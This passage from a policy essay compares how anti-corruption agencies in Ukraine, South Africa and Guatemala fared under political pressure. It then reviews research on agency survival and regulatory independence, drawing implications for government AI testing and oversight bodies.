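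Pressure on the agencies' staff has also continued. *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble* (Katola, 2026) describes a report by campaign groups that lists NABU employees whom the authorities had suspended, charged or detained. The same groups found that the anti-corruption court issued more verdicts in 2025, so the harassment had not stopped the work.

In November 2026 the heads of both agencies complained of a "coordinated media attack". Several current and former officials under investigation had accused them of trying to push Ukraine into a bad peace deal with Russia. Kryvonos said public trust "is the only thing that protects us", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign*. If he is right, a campaign against the agencies' reputation could make it easier to pass another law like that of July 2025, because fewer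 people would protest.

Some of the agencies' critics are not suspects in their investigations. *The Economist*, as summarized in UNN's *NABU, SAPO and HACC are turning into a "parallel government"*, warned that the agencies and the court had become "a law unto themselves" and could choose when to intervene in politics. Investigators with access to politicians' private lives could misuse what they learn, and the independence that protects their cases from the president also makes the investigators harder to correct. The strongest reply is that they must still prove their cases in court, but this is less convincing to critics who also distrust the court.

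### South Africa and the duty to keep an independent unit

South Africa's Scorpions were an anti-corruption unit inside the National Prosecuting Authority. Parliament disbanded them and gave their work to a new police unit, the Hawks, under two laws promulgated on 27 January 2009, according to *Glenister v President (2011)*. The blog Constitutionally Speaking attributes the closure to reluctance within the governing African National Congress to see its leaders and their associates investigated.

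Hugh Glenister, a businessman, had tried to stop the closure in 2008. The Constitutional Court unanimously refused because Parliament was still working on the legislation (Singh, 2014). Courts normally wait for the legislature to finish where the two are separate, but this meant that Glenister could not win until the damage had begun.

He sued again once the laws had passed, and this time he won by five votes to four. In *Glenister v President of the Republic of South Africa and Others* (2011), decided on 17 March, the Constitutional Court ruled that the state must have an adequately independent anti-corruption unit. Politicsweb sets out the majority's reasoning:

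- The constitution obliges the state to protect people's rights, and the steps it takes must be reasonable.
- International agreements that Parliament has approved bind the country, and several of them require independent anti-corruption bodies.
- To ignore those agreements by creating a unit that is not adequately independent is unreasonable, and therefore unconstitutional.

The Hawks failed this test. The court gave Parliament 18 months to amend the law, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *State’s Obligation to Establish an Independent Anti-Corruption Body*, but the court did not bring back the Scorpions. It ruled more than two years after the laws that closed the Scorpions. By Parliament's deadline in September 2012, politicians had been free of the Scorpions for more than three and a half years.

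Parliament kept the Hawks, which had replaced the Scorpions, but amended the police law that governed them. In 2014, five years after the Scorpions closed, Glenister and the Helen Suzman Foundation, a research and campaign group, were back before the Constitutional Court of South Africa. The court had to decide whether the amended law made the Hawks independent enough to meet the constitutional standard.

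A constitutional duty is harder to remove than an ordinary statute because a simple parliamentary majority cannot repeal it. The duty also applies to any body that replaces the original, so a government cannot satisfy it with a replacement that exists in name only. But South Africa's judges could only set a standard. They could not restore the Scorpions' staff, informants and momentum, just as the European ruling against Hungary did not return András Jóri to office. A similar argument for an AI oversight body would need a binding international agreement that requires such a body, and a court that enforces the state's agreements against its own legislature.

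### Guatemala and capacity from outside

The UN-backed International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) started work in 2007. It investigated corruption and organized crime alongside Guatemalan police and prosecutors. In April 2015, with CICIG's support, they arrested several high-ranking officials in a customs fraud case known as La Línea, according to the Global Initiative.

The commission worked with the Guatemalan authorities mainly through a special prosecutor's office, FECI. Over 12 years the commission identified 70 criminal structures and helped to prosecute more than 400 people, according to Latin America Reports' *Farewell to Guatemala’s anti-corruption commission* (2019). The UN secretary-general's spokesman credited the commission with a "decisive contribution" to the country's ability to investigate and prosecute, the Red Deer Advocate reported.

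The commission depended on the state it was investigating for office space, security, and trustworthy investigators and prosecutors to work with. In a report on the commission's record, IBI Consultants judged these needs "ultimately impossible to reconcile" with the commission's task.

The conflict became open when the commission and national prosecutors tried to lift President Jimmy Morales's immunity to investigate his campaign funding. The legislature refused. The commission and prosecutors also brought a case against his son and brother, whom a court later cleared. Morales, who denied wrongdoing, announced on 31 August 2018 that the commission would get no new mandate, according to VOA. It closed on 3 September 2019. Because the mandate had an expiry date, Morales could let it run out without repealing anything. The bill on the US AI testing center has the same weakness because of its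 five-year limit.

In a 2019 poll, 72% of Guatemalans viewed the commission favourably, but when it closed there was no wave of protest like Ukraine's. An observer acknowledged to DW that people were not taking to the streets. The commission had also lost an important foreign supporter. The Globe Post (2019) reports that the first Trump administration turned against it after targets of its investigations paid for lobbying in the United States. The outlet suggests that the change may also have been a reward for Guatemala moving its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

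The commission's Guatemalan partners soon became vulnerable. FECI was due to take over the unfinished investigations, but the attorney general, Consuelo Porras, did not publicly support its head, Juan Francisco Sandoval. Thelma Aldana, a former attorney general who had worked closely with the commission, was already living in exile when it closed, according to BusinessDay. WOLA, a human rights organization, warned that the authorities were criminalizing prosecutors and lawyers who had fought corruption.

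Guatemala kept some of the expertise the commission had brought, but the people who had it became targets once the commission could no longer protect them. FECI's reliance on the attorney general resembled the arrangement that Ukraine's law of July 2025 would have made permanent. The British AI Security Institute, which now offers its expertise to other countries, could run into the same problem as the commission, because it can teach foreign officials to test AI models but cannot stop their governments from firing them or ignoring their results.

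### What AI oversight bodies have and lack

Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies had mass support, and the country's government needed outside money and was applying to join the European Union, which insisted on the agencies' independence. Most AI oversight bodies have none of these three advantages.

Polls suggest that Americans support independent checks on AI, but Guatemala's experience shows that public support alone can do little to protect an oversight body. Ukrainians have lived with corruption for decades and rank it among their most pressing problems, whereas few people know what an AI testing center does. When the US center stopped its reports, mainly senators objected publicly. A serious AI accident could change that, though a government might also blame the testers for the accident.

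No foreign lender could put comparable pressure on the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Other countries often depend on the United States for AI, as Britain found when the White House restricted the British institute's access to American models. Lenders could set conditions about AI authorities for a government that needed outside loans, but only if they thought the subject as important as corruption.

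EU accession could protect some AI authorities, because candidates have to align their laws with the EU's, which now include the AI Act. But the act says much less about independence than the EU's demands on Ukraine do. The incentive also weakens once a country has joined. Hungary was already a member when it removed its data protection commissioner.

It also helped Ukraine's protesters that most of the damage came from one law, passed on a single day, whose repeal they could demand. The US center lost its public voice through private instructions and gradual changes, so its supporters had no single decision to oppose.

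## What studies of many agencies find

Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies and the American privacy board became well known because politicians attacked them, so their histories can't show how common such attacks are. Some political scientists have studied hundreds of public agencies, including many that nobody attacked. They examine how long agencies survive and whether regulators with strong legal protection are more independent of politicians in practice.

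### Why the survival counts disagree

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined the common opinion that government agencies rarely close. He compared the organizations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973, 421 in all. Of those that existed in 1923, only 27, or about 15%, had closed by 1973.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found a much higher rate. He listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59%, though his text gives 62%.

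Much of the difference comes from the samples. Kaufman missed many short-lived agencies, because one that opened in 1930 and closed in 1945, for example, appears in neither of his lists. In a slightly revised version of Lewis's data, the median agency had lasted only ten years when it ended or the study stopped. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure. Lewis's list contains no agency founded before 1946, so it leaves out many of the oldest survivors.

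Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared completely, or if its name, location and functions all changed, so a simple renaming or transfer did not count. By this definition, about 3.9% of existing agencies ended in an average year. Many of these endings were reorganizations, and the work usually continued elsewhere. For example, when the government created a single drug enforcement agency, it closed four older ones. The 59% therefore overstates how often governments set out to destroy an agency.

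The same definition misses most of the harm that American oversight bodies suffered in 2025 and 2026. The US government's AI testing center stopped publishing, the privacy board lost its quorum and the audit board got new leaders, but all three would count as having survived. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) defends the narrow definition on the grounds that governments rarely make an agency ineffective without closing it, and that deep budget cuts often come shortly before formal closure. The recent cases suggest that governments do this more often than the paper assumed, at least to bodies that investigate or test. Lewis's list also leaves out inspectors general, advisory bodies and research institutions, and a testing center might count as a research institution.

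Death rates for American agencies may not apply elsewhere. Glor (2013) searched for studies of how often organizations die and found 33, of which 21 passed checks for bias and extreme results. The US federal government had the highest average death rate, higher even than private companies. Some of that gap could arise because the studies define death differently.

### Statutes and other legal protections

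Congress created some of the agencies in Lewis's list by statute, and presidents or departments created the rest. In any given year, the statutory agencies were about half as likely to end as the others. Kaufman had found no difference between the two groups.

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) estimated how several legal protections affect an agency's chance of lasting 50 years.

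| Protection | Share of agencies that had it | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60%, against 20% without it |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | About 35%, against 25% without them |
| Limits on seats held by one party | 5% | More than twice as high |

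These estimates are largely projections from a statistical model, because only agencies founded in the first two years of the period could have reached age 50 by the end of 1997. Only 23 agencies had party limits. The evidence for fixed terms is the weakest of the four, and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Commissions without these protections were less durable than agencies under a single head, so a board is not necessarily safer than a director.

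It is also hard to tell whether the statute itself protects an agency, because agencies with powerful supporters are more likely to get a statute, and that support may be what prevents their closure. Lewis accounted for each agency's function, whether it had its own line in the budget, and whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House when it was created, but he had no direct measure of outside support. A bill to codify the US center might therefore reduce its risk of closure by less than half. But the center already has supporters in both parties and among developers, so legal protection may be what it most lacks.

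Carpenter and Lewis's estimates imply that an agency created by statute is about 65% less likely to end in a given year than one created by a president's executive order, and that an agency created by a department's own order is about 30% less likely to end than one created by executive order. The Commerce Department created the US center at a president's direction, so the center belongs to one of the two least secure groups, whether it is classed under executive orders or departmental orders.

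Fixed terms protect officials less than they did in 1997, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress often can't also restrict the president's grounds for dismissal. Even before that ruling, fixed terms delayed presidents only briefly. Lewis cites Snyder and Weingast's finding that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments in about two years on average.

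Exemption from budget review also protects agencies less than a reader might infer from the table. It limits the White House's influence over what an agency asks Congress for, so it would not have helped the inspectors general's shared council, which lost money that Congress had already appropriated. The exempt group also includes government corporations and agencies that belong to Congress or the courts, and these may last for reasons that have little to do with the budget.

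### What happens when the other party takes power

An agency is more likely to be closed when its founders' opponents hold office. In his 2002 article, Lewis estimated that the annual risk of closure rises by about 67% when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk is also roughly twice as high when one party controls both Congress and the White House, because the agency then has fewer defenders who can block its closure. By his calculation, a complete change from one party's control to the other's more than triples the risk.

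At the average rate of 3.9%, the first figure implies a risk of about 3% a year under the founding party's presidents and 5% under the other party's. Over a four-year term, the risks are about 11% and 18%, so most agencies survive a president from the other party, at least in name.

The US center opened under a Democratic president while Republicans controlled the House. In January 2025 a Republican president took office, and his party controlled both chambers. Taken at face value, Lewis's estimates imply that the center's annual risk of closure at least tripled that month. Its survival for nearly two years since doesn't contradict the estimates, because even with a 10% risk each year, it would have an 81% chance of lasting two years.

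This result supports the common-fate argument, because a change of president at once raises the risk for every agency founded under the other party. Bodies founded under different parties should be less likely to fall at the same time, although a president who opposed AI oversight might target them regardless of which party founded them.

Statutes protect British bodies less, because a Commons majority can repeal them. Lewis's 2004 article cites Moe and Caldwell, who argue that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems do better by spreading a policy's benefits widely and organizing the people who gain from it. By that reasoning, the UK AI Security Institute may gain as much security from the developers and foreign governments that use its work as it would from an act of Parliament.

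### When the risk is greatest

In the older view, which Carpenter and Lewis trace to Anthony Downs and others, an agency is most vulnerable just after its creation and becomes safer as it builds support. Theories of agency design suggested instead that if founders protect an agency well, it should be safest at first and become more exposed as they lose power.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of being closed rises and then falls as politicians learn about it. An agency's failures are rare, so its creators know little about it in the first years. Closing it is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, which gives them a reason to wait for more evidence. As failures accumulate at the weaker agencies, politicians close some of those agencies. Most of the agencies that remain have good records, so the risk falls.

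They tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, after removing those that Congress or a president had meant to be temporary. Of these, 227 (57%) had ended. The risk of closure rose and then fell, but the date of the peak depends on the method. One model puts it in the second or fifth year, and others put it between the fifth and twelfth. The article's abstract gives five years, while its conclusion gives twelve. The early rise is also uncertain. The odds of closure in the fifth year were about double those in the first, but the difference barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance.

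The study also doesn't show that learning causes the pattern. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that closures would follow soon after visible failures, but left this for others to test. They did account for changes of party, so elections alone are less likely to explain the rise.

They also found that governments closed fewer agencies when the budget deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay and moving its work elsewhere. A minister who cites savings as the reason for closing an AI body may therefore have another motive, particularly if the body is as small as the US center.

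The American and British institutes both turned three in November 2026, and the EU's AI Office is almost as old. If the pattern holds, they have left the safest period and face several years of higher risk. A serious AI accident that their tests missed would be the kind of event Carpenter and Lewis expect to lead to closure.

### Whether legal independence works in practice

A regulator can survive while a minister dictates its decisions. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) tested how closely actual independence follows formal independence. They studied 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, across seven fields including competition, energy, medicines and financial markets.

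Actual independence is hard to observe, so Hanretty and Koop used the careers of 321 chief executives of regulators as a substitute. They borrowed two measures that Alex Cukierman and colleagues had developed for central banks. The first is the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of the regulator's chief executive. The second is the turnover rate, which is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays, so an average stay of five years gives a rate of 0.2. They put both measures on a common scale and averaged them, treating low values as a sign of independence.

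Studies of many agencies find that formal independence is important in determining how independent an agency is in practice. The country's rule of law also matters, as does its number of veto players, meaning the people or parties whose agreement a government needs before it can act. A government that respects its courts may be used to leaving regulators alone too. A coalition finds it harder to punish a regulator than a single party does, because its members must agree on the punishment.

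The main weakness is that an agency head can keep the job for years by obeying the government. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 heads who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen had led agencies where no change of government had brought a new head within six months, and the biographies of the other eight gave no sign of obedience. This is reassuring about the longest-serving heads, but it is weaker evidence about those who served for six or eight years.

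The first measure's six-month limit would also have excluded Erica Williams, who left the American audit board six months and two days after Donald Trump returned to office. Neither measure would detect an instruction to stop publishing, or a budget cut that didn't make the head resign.

Their measure of formal independence is similarly biased toward leaders. It weights each legal rule by how well it separates more independent agencies from less independent ones.

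| Legal rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the head may hold other public posts | 1.52 |
| Whether the head serves a fixed term | 1.16 |
| Grounds for dismissing the head | 0.58 |
| Who controls the budget | 0.16 |
| Where the money comes from | 0.13 |
| Who controls personnel policy | 0.13 |

A low weight means that a rule is a poor predictor of an agency's other legal protections, not that money or staff are unimportant. But the study's main finding is mostly about rules for leaders, so it is little help in judging whether fees or a separate budget would keep an AI regulator independent of ministers.

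Veto players also protect a body only against actions that require their consent, and the halt to the US center's reports did not require it. The European Union has many veto players, but all of them accepted the postponement of the AI Act's main duties within eight months of the Commission's proposal.

### Whether oversight bodies protect one another

The best evidence for protection in this research comes from studies of networks. Hanretty and Koop summarize Martino Maggetti's comparison of regulators in ten Western European countries. Maggetti linked actual independence to a regulator's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players, but did not find formal independence to be important. Hanretty and Koop also cite Daniel Carpenter's history of early twentieth-century American agencies, which attributes the agencies' freedom to reputations built on broad and diverse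 networks.

These findings fit the idea that a well-connected body is harder to control. But independence could also lead to connections, since a regulator already free of its minister can more easily join a European network and speak for itself there. Knowing which usually came first would help, because independence gained after joining a network could not explain why a regulator joined.

Even if regulators clearly joined a network before their government stopped interfering, the network might not be the cause. A government that wanted strong regulators might let them join one year and stop interfering the next. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare regulators that had similar governments but joined networks at different times for reasons unrelated to what those governments wanted, such as when a European law created the network for their field.

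Testing whether attacks spread from one watchdog to another requires a different kind of study. Lewis, like Carpenter and Lewis, estimated the risk to each agency from its own features and from national politics, but did not test whether closing one agency raised the risk to its neighbours. A suitable study would record the date of every hostile act against many watchdogs in many countries, then check whether an attack on one made attacks on the others more likely, beyond the effect of a hostile government taking office. Without accounting for the change of government, the dismissals of January 2025 would look like an attack that spread, even though one new administration carried out all of them.

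### Applying the results to AI bodies

None of these studies covers an AI oversight body. Lewis's data end in 1997, and Hanretty and Koop's regulators work in older fields where the law and the industry have had decades to settle. The studies' results are a reasonable starting point for AI regulators with a statute and a single head. They apply less well to safety institutes, which don't regulate anyone, and hardly at all to private auditors.

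The finding about changes of party probably applies most widely, because it depends much more on who holds power than on what an agency does. The finding about statutes should also apply, though the size of the effect is less certain. AI bodies may attract more interference than an average agency as their subject becomes more prominent. Hanretty and Koop cite Ringquist and colleagues, who found that an issue's prominence and complexity were the main influences on whether American legislators intervened in regulatory decisions.

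There are too few AI bodies for a comparable study yet. Twelve safety institutes with an average closure risk of 3.9% a year would produce about one closure every two years, so a researcher would need decades to collect enough closures to compare institutes that have a statutory basis with those that don't.

Researchers could get results sooner by recording smaller losses at each institute, such as when it loses a director, stops publishing or is refused access to a new model, and how long each interruption lasts. They would still need to be careful about treating institutes as separate cases, because the same White House office was involved in both the American and the British interruptions of 2026.
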